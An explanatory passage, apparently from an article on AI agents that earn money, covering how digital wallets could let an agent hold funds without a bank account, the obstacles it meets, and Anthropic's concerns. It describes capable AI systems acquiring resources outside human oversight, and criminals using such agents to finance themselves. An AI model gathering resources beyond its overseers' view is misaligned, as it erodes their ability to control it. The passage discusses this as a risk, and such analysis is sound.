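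Digital currencies remove the need for a bank account. Any person or program that has the secret key to a digital wallet can spend its contents. An AI agent would still have to find customers who pay in that currency and a cloud company that accepts it. Many exchanges and large cloud companies also ask for identification. If someone stole the key or a supplier failed to deliver, the agent could not go to court.

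Anthropic raised two concerns about agents that can reliably earn money. In the longer term, more capable systems may have their own reasons to acquire resources without human oversight, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. In the nearer term, criminals could use such agents to finance their activities. A criminal would supply the name and bank account, so the main remaining obstacle would be that the agents in these shops have not earned enough to cover their costs.
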